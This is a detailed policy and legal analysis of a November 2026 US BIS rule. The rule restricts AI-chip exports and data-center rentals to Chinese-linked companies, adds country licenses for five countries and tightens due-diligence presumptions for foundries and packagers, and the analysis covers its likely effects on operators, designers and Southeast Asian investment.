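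The allowance for shipments already on their way has conditions. BIS's usual clause covers goods that were aboard a ship, plane or truck on the effective date under an actual order, and whose export is completed within the time allowed. Servers still in a Taiwanese warehouse on November 19 would not qualify under such a clause, even if the buyer had paid for them.

Comments go to the federal rulemaking portal under docket number BIS-2026-0628. The comment period ends on January 19 because the sixtieth day after publication is a federal holiday. A company can mark details about its customers or prices confidential, but it must also file a public version. BIS has published answers to frequently asked questions, and its annual conference takes place on January 11 and 12, according to the BIS home page. Companies can use both to learn BIS's views before they comment.

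### Did earlier deployments already need a license?

BIS also asserts in the rule that some earlier deployments serving D:5 or Macau companies needed licenses all along. Morrison Foerster calls this claim, among others, contestable. If BIS is right, some operators with existing Chinese customers have been in violation since before the rule existed.

BIS's case depends mainly on the word "for". According to the wording on the BIS website, the headquarters license covers chips sent "for an entity" based in a D:5 country or Macau, and a chip can be for someone who never owns it. If a Malaysian firm built a data center to a Chinese company's specifications, bought the chips that company chose and rented all of them to it for five years, we would naturally say the chips were for the Chinese company. The supplier and operator may have arranged the purchase this way because a direct sale would have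 needed a license.

The claim is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider, which buys chips to serve any customer. If a Chinese company later rents a fifth of them, it would be hard to argue that the original shipment was for that company. The older control's example of a cloud provider headquartered in China also weakens the claim, because such a provider takes delivery of the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has worded the existing requirement inconsistently. In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS said the requirement applied to exports "to entities" headquartered in these places, but in the November rule it says the requirement applies to shipments "for entities" headquartered there. A company that read the guidance in June would have had little reason to consider where its tenants were headquartered.

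The May 2025 guidance on cloud providers is a better argument against BIS's claim than the best-known objection, the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. The guidance came out after the headquarters license and dealt with the delivery of chips. If every shipment for a Chinese tenant already needed a license, BIS would have had little reason to warn suppliers only about weapons and military-intelligence work. The advisory opinions don't settle the question because they concern the provider's service, not the earlier delivery of the chips.

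BIS also calls the data-center license a "logical extension of existing controls," and an extension normally covers something the earlier control didn't. BIS could answer that the old control covered data centers built for a Chinese tenant and the new one adds the rest, which seems to be its most defensible position. That reading would protect most general cloud providers but leave a smaller number of purpose-built sites at risk.

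The Hogan Lovells note *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reports that, "until further notice from BIS," the May 2026 guidance doesn't require data centers to stop using or servicing chips they received without a required license. This helps sites keep running, but BIS hasn't promised to overlook the original shipments. The usual time limit for civil penalties is five years, so BIS can still act on deliveries from as far back as the start of the headquarters license.

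This makes the February deadline awkward for some operators. A license applicant has to tell BIS which Chinese company it serves, when the service began and which chips it uses. BIS could use the same facts to argue that the original delivery was illegal. An operator that keeps the service running without applying risks being cut off from new chips. A lawyer would probably advise the operator of a purpose-built site to consider submitting a voluntary disclosure with its application, since BIS reduces penalties for companies that come forward. Applying is less risky for a general cloud provider.

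### Can BIS restrict a service that simply continues?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies to transactions by foreigners as well as Americans, and it allows controls on particular end uses. BIS therefore has strong authority over new shipments to data centers. It is requiring a license to send a chip somewhere, as it always has, and basing that requirement on the chip's intended use.

BIS also has a fairly strong legal case when an operator switches chips from serving Malaysian banks to serving a Chinese company, because the Act treats a change of end use or end user as an in-country transfer. The operator could reply that it was always the end user, and that its end use was always renting out computing power. BIS would answer that the new section treats serving a D:5 or Macau company above the threshold as a separate use. Nothing in the Act seems to prevent BIS from making that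 distinction.

By contrast, a service that began in 2025 and continues unchanged involves no export, reexport or transfer after November 19, because the chips stay where they are and the customer and the work remain the same. The Act also covers some activities of American persons, but mainly those connected with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence, which wouldn't include a Malaysian firm renting computing power to an internet company. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, a guide to the House bill by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that what many people see as a gap in BIS's authority over cloud computing helped the bill pass the House.

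The gap may explain why BIS says that an operator that doesn't get a license by February 17 will "face future export restrictions." BIS does not say there that continuing the service is a violation, which would expose the operator to fines. Restricting future exports is clearly within BIS's power. It could put the operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, or tell chip suppliers in writing that they need a license for any shipment to that operator. It could do either without showing that the continued service was itself a transfer.

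The threat, like blacklisting in general, matters less to a company with one large cluster, one Chinese customer and no plans to expand. That company might run its chips until they wore out, if they had been delivered legally and it could manage without American spare parts. The House bill would let BIS regulate such a service directly.

### Why BIS took no comments first

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and then wait at least 30 days before a regulation takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from these requirements, and BIS routinely relies on the exemption, so it didn't need to show an emergency. There is also a practical reason to move quickly, since a proposal with a 60-day comment period would have given Chinese companies and their suppliers two months to ship chips and start services under the old law.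 BIS opened a comment period voluntarily and can leave the rule unchanged after it closes.

The same part of the Act removes the ordinary route for challenging a regulation in court. A data-center company can't sue on the ground that BIS chose 12 million TPP arbitrarily or ignored its own advisory opinions. It could still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but courts accept such claims only in extreme cases. The disputed points are more likely to come up if BIS tries to punish someone. A company facing a civil fine can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, where it could cite the 2009 letter and the 2025 guidance to argue that it had no fair warning.

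## When the country and headquarters licenses also apply

A supplier also has to check whether it needs two licenses besides the data-center license. The headquarters license depends on which company gets the chips, and the country license depends on where the chips go. One shipment can fall under all three requirements. The supplier would then normally file a single application, but it has to satisfy BIS on each requirement.

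### The headquarters license

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the headquarters license requirement in October 2023, the month before it took effect, in a rule that also extended the country license to more than forty countries. Japan and Malaysia were not among them, so without the headquarters license a Chinese company could still have bought chips through a subsidiary there. Under the regulations in force in 2024, the headquarters license applied to shipments for D:5 or Macau companies in places where the country license did not already apply.

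The requirement covers both grades of chip, 3A090.a and the weaker 3A090.b, and the servers that contain them. It has no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single H100.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the stronger grade from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide license, some exporters therefore thought this requirement might have lapsed too. BIS confirmed in its guidance of May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied.

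According to the guidance, only the stronger grade had moved, so under the exporters' looser reading a seller would, oddly, still have needed a license to send an L40 to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to send an H100, which has more than five times the computing power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* also points out that the May 2025 announcement neither repealed the Diffusion Rule nor changed any earlier requirement. BIS therefore seems to have the better argument, but it took a year to state its position. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were shipped during that year. The guidance directs exporters to the procedure for voluntary disclosure, which Greenberg Traurig takes as a possible sign that BIS expects companies to review their past sales.

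Two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), let suppliers ship some of the less powerful covered chips without a license. In the 2024 text, they can waive the headquarters license requirement but no other requirement in part 744 of the EAR. The data-center license requirement is also in part 744. Unless the new rule changed that limit on the exceptions, a supplier might be able to sell L40s to a Chinese subsidiary under an exception but still need a license to send the same cards to a data center that rents them to the subsidiary above the threshold.

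### The country license and its five new countries

The country license applies to every buyer in a listed country, apart from the exclusions below. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as Kazakhstan. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores the earlier license requirement for these two groups and D:5, a requirement the Diffusion Rule had made part of its worldwide scheme. The earlier requirement excluded countries that also belong to Group A:5 or A:6, two lists of more trusted partners, such as Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

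The Gulf states are the best example of how such a license works in practice. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. So a country license can be granted, and requiring one gives the US government a say in who builds large data centers in a country and on what terms.

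The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the risk of diversion as its reason for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It calls this risk "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable" in its background section. These are different standards, because a country's risk could be somewhat above normal and still be acceptable to BIS.

The suspicions about Megaspeed account well enough for Malaysia and Singapore, and Megaspeed has a Thai affiliate. Indonesia fits this explanation less well. In the best-known case there, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, a Shanghai AI company got the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Nobody had diverted the chips from where the seller sent them, and the data-center license addresses this kind of access.

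Brazil is the most puzzling choice. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for not explaining it, and suggests that the most likely reason is TikTok's plan for a large data center at the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. If that is right, the country license covers a case that the data-center license doesn't. A Brazilian company could own the chips and rent them to TikTok's parent, ByteDance, only to recommend videos. The exemption for recommender systems would free the company from the data-center license, but it would still need a country license to bring in the chips.

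Whether chips need a country license depends on their destination. Under the EAR, an item that only passes through a country counts as an export to its final destination, so servers that change ships in Singapore on their way from Taiwan to Osaka don't need a license for Singapore. If a Singaporean distributor buys the servers for its own stock, however, Singapore is a destination, and a later sale to Malaysia is a reexport that also needs a license. When the distributor already has a Malaysian buyer, one license that names both companies could cover the whole journey.

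Chips that reached the five countries before November 19 can stay there and keep running. But the requirement covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian operator needs a license to sell its old servers to another Malaysian company. Replacing one ordinary tenant with another presumably doesn't count as a transfer. Otherwise, a bank would need BIS's approval to rent a few chips in Johor, and the separate rules for Chinese tenants would be mostly redundant in Malaysia.

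### The exclusion for American companies

In the five countries, chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a country license if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the American company must be the ultimate consignee (the last party to receive the goods) or the end user, and the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report the transaction.

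Buying through an American distributor therefore doesn't qualify a Malaysian buyer for the exclusion. Having an American tenant probably doesn't either, since a company that only rents computing time is arguably not the chips' end user. A Singaporean operator in Johor would be unwise to skip the license just because Microsoft is its main customer. If Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary takes delivery of the chips itself, the exclusion clearly applies.

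The exclusion depends on the report, so an American operator relies on its supplier to file it. If a server maker in Taiwan ships to the operator in Johor and never reports the shipment, the exclusion doesn't apply and the shipment needs a license. The operator would be wise to ask for a copy of the report before accepting the servers.

A supplier would need the headquarters license to deliver chips to a site in Malaysia that belongs to a California company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The company's US headquarters seems to satisfy the exclusion, but the license still applies because the parent also makes it a D:5 company.

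The exclusion covers only the five new countries, so an American company that builds a data center in Saudi Arabia gets no benefit from it. The difference makes some sense if BIS is worried about diversion in Southeast Asia and Brazil, since US courts can reach an American operator, and the operator has a lot to lose if its chips disappear. It also helps American cloud companies commercially, because they can keep expanding in Johor while their local competitors apply for licenses.

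### How BIS can add countries, and what it threatens

The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. A company that orders chips for a planned data center in the Philippines, for example, could need a license by the time the chips are due for delivery in two years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists several possible consequences:

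- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies or people involved in the evasion

Only the last of these targets the people who broke the rule. The others would affect a whole country, including companies that had nothing to do with AI. Import restrictions would need a law other than the EAR, such as Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which President Trump used for January's chip tariff. A lower status could hurt Singapore in particular because it belongs to Group A:6, whose members can receive some controlled goods, including many besides AI chips, under a license exception.

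It is hard to say what a government would have to do, or fail to do, to count as tolerating evasion. Malaysia, for example, doesn't make it a crime to rent chips to a Chinese company without an American license. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, which helps prevent smuggling but not unlicensed rentals.

According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Malaysian Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that his officials lacked proper records of chip customers and had asked the United States for the importers' names. That request seems fair, since Malaysia's government may face penalties for what those importers do. The country license should give BIS many of the names from now on, because non-American buyers will appear in applications and American ones in suppliers' reports. US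 law shields license applications from public disclosure but allows the Secretary of Commerce to release them in the national interest.

Malaysia had earlier promised to tell its 117 approved data-center projects about the requirements once Washington officially communicated them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Neither government promised in these statements to enforce the American rule.

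Malaysia's Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The country license does nearly the opposite, since it exempts American companies and applies to the others. The license requirement binds whoever ships or transfers the chips, so his consent isn't legally necessary. But if Malaysia declined to help inspect non-American sites, BIS would have to decide whether that counted as tolerating evasion.

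### Five cases

Each operator in the cases below is a general cloud provider with no other D:5 or Macau customers. It orders new B200s after November 19 and rents them out for work other than recommendations. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, 400 B200s total 14.4 million TPP, which is above the 12 million threshold, and 300 total 10.8 million, which is below it.

| Case | Data-center license | Headquarters license | Country license |
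|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A Singaporean operator in Johor rents 400 B200s to a European bank | No | No | Yes |
| 2. A Japanese operator in Osaka rents 400 B200s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary | Yes | No | No |
| 3. A US operator in Johor rents 400 B200s to a Chinese company | Yes | No | No, if the supplier reports the shipment |
| 4. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys B200s itself | Probably, above 12 million TPP | Yes, for any number | Yes, for any number |
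| 5. The operator in Osaka rents only 300 B200s to the Singapore subsidiary | No | No | No |

In the first case, nobody involved has any connection to China. The operator's supplier needs a license simply because the chips are going to Malaysia and the operator isn't American. If the operator put the same chips in Osaka, it could serve the bank without any of the three licenses.

In the second case, the subsidiary's parent in China matters, but its own address in Singapore doesn't, because the chips go to Japan. In the second, third and fifth cases, the "no" under the headquarters license holds for a general cloud provider but might not hold for a site built only for that customer.

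The fourth case can involve all three licenses. The data-center license probably applies to a large purchase because the subsidiary's own data center would supply computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, and the description from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't require the operator and the customer to be different companies. This may add little in practice, since the supplier has to apply for a license anyway. If the subsidiary wanted H200s instead, it might hope for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026. But BIS mentions only exports to China and Macau in its summary of that policy, so a supplier should ask whether a subsidiary in Malaysia gets the same treatment.

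The operator in the fifth case can add 33 chips before it needs a license, or none if its chips come in GB200 racks, where each chip has a higher TPP.

Buying is thus much more restricted than renting. A supplier needs a license to deliver even one B200 to the Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka, but the subsidiary can rent 333 of them there without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that it was "further aligning" the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, but in this respect the two still differ considerably. A Chinese company that needs a few hundred chips abroad now has a strong reason to rent them.

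American operators are exempt from the country license but not the data-center license. This is because they may be less likely to lose chips to smugglers, but can rent them to a Chinese company as easily as any other operator. An American operator in Johor can bring in 400 B200s for a European bank with only a report from its supplier, while a Singaporean operator there needs a country license. If the bank leaves and a Chinese company takes over all 400 chips, both operators have to apply for a data-center license.

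## What changes for chip designers, foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent enough AI chips can also design its own and pay a factory in Taiwan or South Korea to make them. US law covers these chips because the factory uses American machines and software. If a chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, the factory needs a license to send it to a Chinese company. But the factory often doesn't know how fast the chip is, so it can't tell whether it needs a license.

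### Who makes a chip, and who knows what it is for

Most advanced chips pass through three companies. A designer, such as Nvidia or Apple, designs the circuits and sends the layout to a foundry as a computer file. The foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, prints many copies of the layout, called dies, on a round slice of silicon. A packager then mounts one or more dies on a base with electrical connections, sometimes adds memory, and tests the result. TSMC and Samsung also do some packaging.

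BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry may not know everything about a chip even though it holds the complete layout. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and working out a chip's performance from the file is hard anyway. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never learn what the finished product contains. A customer could order modest dies and have a packager combine several of them into a product that exceeds the limits.

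The best-known failure involved Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip for data centers, and found a die made by TSMC. The design matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. The think tank CSIS later reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, puts two dies in one package, so TSMC could not have worked out the product's speed from the speed of one die alone.

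In January 2025 BIS blacklisted Sophgo and 15 related companies, including two in Singapore. The same week, it published the foundry due diligence rule, which the November 2026 rule tightens.

### The presumption of January 2025

Under the earlier rules, a foundry had to watch for warning signs, such as a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up its circuits). BIS reversed the burden of proof because it concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits, and that this warning sign didn't help foundries with orders for those chips.

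The 2025 rule covers logic chips, which compute rather than store data, if they are made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process or have transistors that are not flat. Foundries have offered such processes for more than a decade, and nearly all new phones and laptops contain chips made with them. When a foundry or packager wants to ship one of these chips, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the stronger grade, and was designed or marketed for data centers.

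The second half of the presumption extends it to phone chips. A foundry can't rely on the usual exclusion for less powerful chips that aren't meant for data centers until it overcomes the presumption, and the customer's assurance alone isn't enough to do that. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so a distributor or server maker still classifies a chip by its actual performance.

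One way to overcome the presumption is for the foundry to accept a data sheet from an "approved" or "authorized" designer showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits for 3A090.a.

- An approved designer is one that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, as well as Tesla and the car-chip suppliers NXP and Infineon.
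- An authorized designer has not gone through that vetting. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two US lists made up mostly of allies. It can't be located in a D:5 country or Macau, or have its ultimate parent there. It must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Eligibility would have narrowed in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after it applied. A German designer that applies on December 31 would keep the status until late June 2027. One that applied in June 2026 would lose it at the end of 2026 if BIS hadn't approved the designer by then.

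The other ways depend on a transistor count. The foundry can certify the count itself if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise an approved packager can certify it, and BIS listed 24 of them. The finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion for shipments in 2029 or later. The text gives no higher limit for 2028, so under a literal reading the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028.

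The transistor total covers every die in the package that comes from an advanced process. Two dies of 16 billion transistors each would therefore exceed the limit, which stops customers from avoiding it by ordering small dies and combining them. For a quick estimate, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. This usually overestimates the count, because no design fills all the space. If the estimate is over the limit, the foundry can use standard software to count the transistors in the layout file.

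A foundry can check a transistor count, but the count is a crude measure of what a chip can do. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. At the same ratio, a chip with 25 billion transistors would score about 4,950, which is above the 4,800 limit for 3A090.a. This casts doubt on BIS's view that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. A designer could probably get an AI chip past the count deliberately. It would still legally be a 3A090.a chip, and sending it to China without a license would still be illegal, but an honest foundry would have had no reason to stop it.

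### What the November rule removes

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary of the new rule that it has reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers "located in destinations which face a license requirement" for AI chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper 전자신문 (Electronic Times), gives the most detailed account of the change. According to the article, both transistor-count routes are closed if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent headquartered in, a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five countries added to the country license. Such a designer can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorized. Morrison Foerster also describes a change for designers with neither status that depends on their location or their ultimate parent's headquarters.

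| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption before November 19, 2026 | Ways since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia or Qualcomm | Data sheet, or transistor count | The same |
| Authorized, such as a small Japanese or German company | Data sheet, or transistor count | The same, but authorized status narrows after December 31 |
| Neither, in a country with no country license, such as the Philippines | Transistor count | The same |
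| Neither, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Transistor count | None, unless BIS approves the designer |
| Neither, in most D:1 or D:4 countries, such as Kazakhstan or Saudi Arabia | Transistor count | None, unless BIS approves the designer |
| In China or another D:5 country | Transistor count | None |

It is unclear whether the change applies to Israel. If it applies to everyone in Group D:4, Israeli designers would lose the transistor-count route. But BIS's summary refers to places that face a license requirement, and the country license requirement doesn't apply to Israel, so its many chip startups can probably keep using the old routes.

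The last row of the table could matter most. In May 2025 Xiaomi, the Beijing phone maker, introduced the XRING O1, a phone processor with 19 billion transistors that is made by TSMC. Going by Xiaomi's published speed, the part that runs AI programs has a TPP of about 350, which is far too low for a data-center chip. Until November, a transistor count was enough to show that the XRING O1 wasn't one. A company headquartered in China can't become approved or authorized, so according to Electronic Times there is now no way to overcome the presumption for such a chip, and the foundry needs a license to deliver it.

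If that is right, a rule about AI data centers also requires licenses for nearly all the advanced logic chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad, including those for phones and cars. BIS might grant such licenses routinely, but the terms it published in January 2026 for AI chips, such as requiring a US laboratory to test every shipment, would suit phone processors badly. In its summary, BIS doesn't mention phones. It says the change provides "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere, which is consistent with a license requirement this broad but doesn't prove that BIS intended it.

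### A Singapore designer's order

Suppose a Singapore company designs a chip for security cameras and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry. The chip has 25 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. The company is not approved, and it can't become authorized because Singapore is not in Group A:1 or A:5.

Before November 19, the foundry would have started with the quick estimate. If the die measured 240 square millimeters and the process could fit 130 million transistors per square millimeter, the estimate would be 31.2 billion, just over the limit. The foundry would then have counted the transistors in the layout file, found 25 billion, packaged the chip in Taiwan and certified the result. It could have shipped the chips to Singapore without a license. In practice, it could have shipped them even without the count, because BIS wasn't enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license.

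Now the count no longer helps, and Singapore is under the country license. The foundry has to treat a camera chip as a data-center chip and get a license before shipping it to Singapore. The outcome depends on a few other facts:

- If the designer's ultimate parent is American, the shipment can qualify for the exclusion for US companies, provided the foundry reports it.
- If the parent is Chinese, the foundry needs a headquarters license wherever it ships the chips, and BIS can't approve the designer.
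- If the chips go to a camera factory in Japan instead, the presumption still applies, but neither the country license nor, for a designer without Chinese owners, the headquarters license does. The foundry seems to need no license.

BIS has most reason to worry about the Chinese-owned company. Before November, its foundry could have used the transistor count to avoid the headquarters license. Electronic Times says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the limit. The H100 comparison suggests this would have been technically possible.

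The Japanese case leaves a gap because the foundry's license depends on where the chips go and who receives them, as well as who designed them. The designer could later send the chips from Japan to Singapore under their actual classification, since the presumption doesn't bind the designer. But a foundry that knows the chips are only passing through Japan has to treat Singapore as the destination.

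Timing could also hurt the Singapore company. An advanced chip takes three months or more to make, so chips the foundry started in September would not have been ready by November 19. The 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way doesn't cover unfinished chips.

The company's best long-term option is to apply for approval. It has to describe its owners, its business and any ties to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to design and their known uses, and agree to let US officials inspect its sites. A committee of several agencies decides, and considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse, its relationships with other companies and the export controls in its home country. A refusal doesn't create a new license requirement, and the company can apply again.

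### License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing

The parts of an AI server may cross several borders before the server is finished. If each shipment needed a license, the new country license would disrupt factories in Malaysia and Thailand that have no connection to Chinese customers. BIS has avoided much of this disruption by keeping License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), as Morrison Foerster notes.

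The exception, as BIS set it out in January 2025, lets a supplier send covered chips and servers, and the related software and technology, to a private company for developing, producing or storing such items. The company can't be in a D:5 country or Macau, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. For chips under 3A090.a, the designer must also be approved or authorized.

TSMC can therefore send Nvidia dies to a packager in Malaysia without a license, and Nvidia can send the finished chips to a server factory in Thailand. The exception covers only manufacturing, so the usual license requirements apply when the Thai factory sells the servers to a data center in Johor.

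The Singapore designer can't use the exception, because it is neither approved nor authorized. If it wanted a Malaysian company to package its camera chips, the foundry would need a license to send the dies there. Packaging them in Taiwan would be simpler. KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil, both on BIS's list of approved packagers, could lose business from designers in their own countries, because they can no longer clear those designers' chips with a transistor count.

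An authorized designer that loses its status after December 31 also loses access to the exception for any 3A090.a chips it designs. For an AI chip designer in a country such as South Korea, the risk of losing the exception may be a stronger reason to apply on time than the presumption.

### What foundries and packagers have to collect and report

A foundry that works for an authorized designer must send BIS a report every quarter. The report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and lists the designer's chips that fall under 3A090.a or that BIS presumes fall under it. For each chip, it gives the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold. The report for the current quarter, November 1 to January 31, is due at the end of February.

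The foundry attaches a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. They include whether the designer lacks a website, shares an address with a military site, or is paying more than the market price, and whether any company above or below it in its corporate group has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a warning sign that it has to investigate before going ahead.

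A foundry or approved packager did not have to file such a report when it relied only on a transistor count, so BIS could have been unaware of a Singapore designer with a Chinese parent and a 25-billion-transistor chip. Under the new rule, BIS will learn about that designer from a license application or a request for approval. This is probably the most practical gain, even if BIS grants most of the licenses.

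Foundries have to make the same ownership checks that the November rule requires of chip exporters and data-center operators. BIS mentions foreign foundries, but not packagers, in its passage on these checks. A packager that ships chips abroad is still an exporter or reexporter, so relying on the foundry to check ownership would be unwise.

### The burden on makers of ordinary chips

One objection to the presumption is that it treats a phone or car chip as an AI chip until someone proves otherwise. BIS answers that foundries had asked for clearer rules, and that it chose measures they could check. It also argues that most designers can avoid a license, because those in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for the "vast majority" of the foundries' revenue. That is a good answer for the industry as a whole, since companies like Apple, Qualcomm and NXP can supply a data sheet. But it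 does little to help a car-chip startup in Malaysia, which contributes almost nothing to TSMC's revenue and may depend on one chip.

BIS's estimates of the paperwork look low. In January 2025 it expected 375 more license applications a year, as well as 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. A foundry could hardly answer 21 questions about a new customer in that time, let alone investigate a suspicious answer. BIS made these estimates before it closed the transistor-count routes to designers in China and Southeast Asia, so there could now be many more license applications.

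Approval may also be slow. When BIS extended the deadline in April 2026, it said it needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which is how companies apply, but only 20 more approved designers.

In its comment on the 2025 rule, the chip industry association SIA (2025) complained that other governments were making trade deals to open markets while the United States had made none, "to the disadvantage of U.S. semiconductor companies." License requirements add to that disadvantage if they lead foreign customers to look for suppliers outside US control. Few such suppliers make the most advanced chips, but the risk is greater at 16 or 14 nanometers because the Chinese foundry SMIC has made chips of that class since 2019. A Chinese designer of car chips that can't get them made in Taiwan could order them from SMIC.

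South Korean companies may lose orders too. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung, and Electronic Times reports that the main users of the transistor-count routes were small and midsize designers without approved status. Those designers may place fewer orders if each order needs a license. BIS could reduce the harm by restoring the transistor-count routes for chips with a very low TPP, since a foundry that can inspect the layout of a phone processor should be able to tell that it isn't a data-center chip. But the customer would have to let the foundry analyze its design, which contracts often forbid.

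## What has happened since the rule took effect

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and data centers that already served large Chinese customers could keep serving them without a license until February 17. Most of the evidence so far is therefore about what investors, lenders and governments expect to happen. Some of it dates from the days before November 19, when companies knew of the plan but the rule had not yet taken effect.

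### Data-center companies and their lenders

On November 17, the day after BIS filed the rule, shares in two Malaysian companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell more than 19 percent at their lowest point, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). These were lows during the day, so the lasting loss may have been smaller. MN Holdings lays cables and builds substations, and Critical Holdings installs power and cooling equipment. Their profits depend on new construction, so the falls suggest that investors expected fewer new data centers, but they aren't evidence that existing ones had lost customers.

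Malaysia has a lot of data center construction at stake. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). That was 35.2 percent of all the investment the country approved. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion.

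Approved investments are still only plans, and some were probably too ambitious from the start. According to the trade minister's figures, Malaysia's 117 data centers could draw up to 23,500 megawatts. Peak demand in Peninsular Malaysia was about 20,000 megawatts in 2024, so operators might never have built all of this capacity, even without the rule.

The most alarming forecast comes from an anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project and told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is weak evidence and seems to describe the worst case. The same source said that operators may have reserved half of their future electricity for Chinese clients, so nearly all of those clients would have to drop out for half the capacity to be lost. Operators also had a reason to reserve more electricity than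 they were sure to need, because the profit from locking in a price could exceed the penalty for leaving the electricity unused.

DayOne, a Singapore data-center company, earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer and 84.3 percent from its two largest. These figures come from *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026), a Korean article that draws on Reuters. Reuters presumed that the largest customer was ByteDance. In October, a month before the rule, DayOne obtained about $3.67 billion in additional financing to expand in Johor. If its main customer left, DayOne would have far less income to repay its lenders.

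ByteDance might not have to leave, though, because the recommender exemption can cover the chips used to choose videos for TikTok's users. Industry sources told Mustaffa that the effect on Malaysia would be uneven because its data centers also run social media and online shops. DayOne mainly provides buildings, power and cooling, so it might keep collecting rent for a time even if a tenant couldn't get chips. A lender mainly needs to know whether the lease lets the tenant leave if BIS refuses a license.

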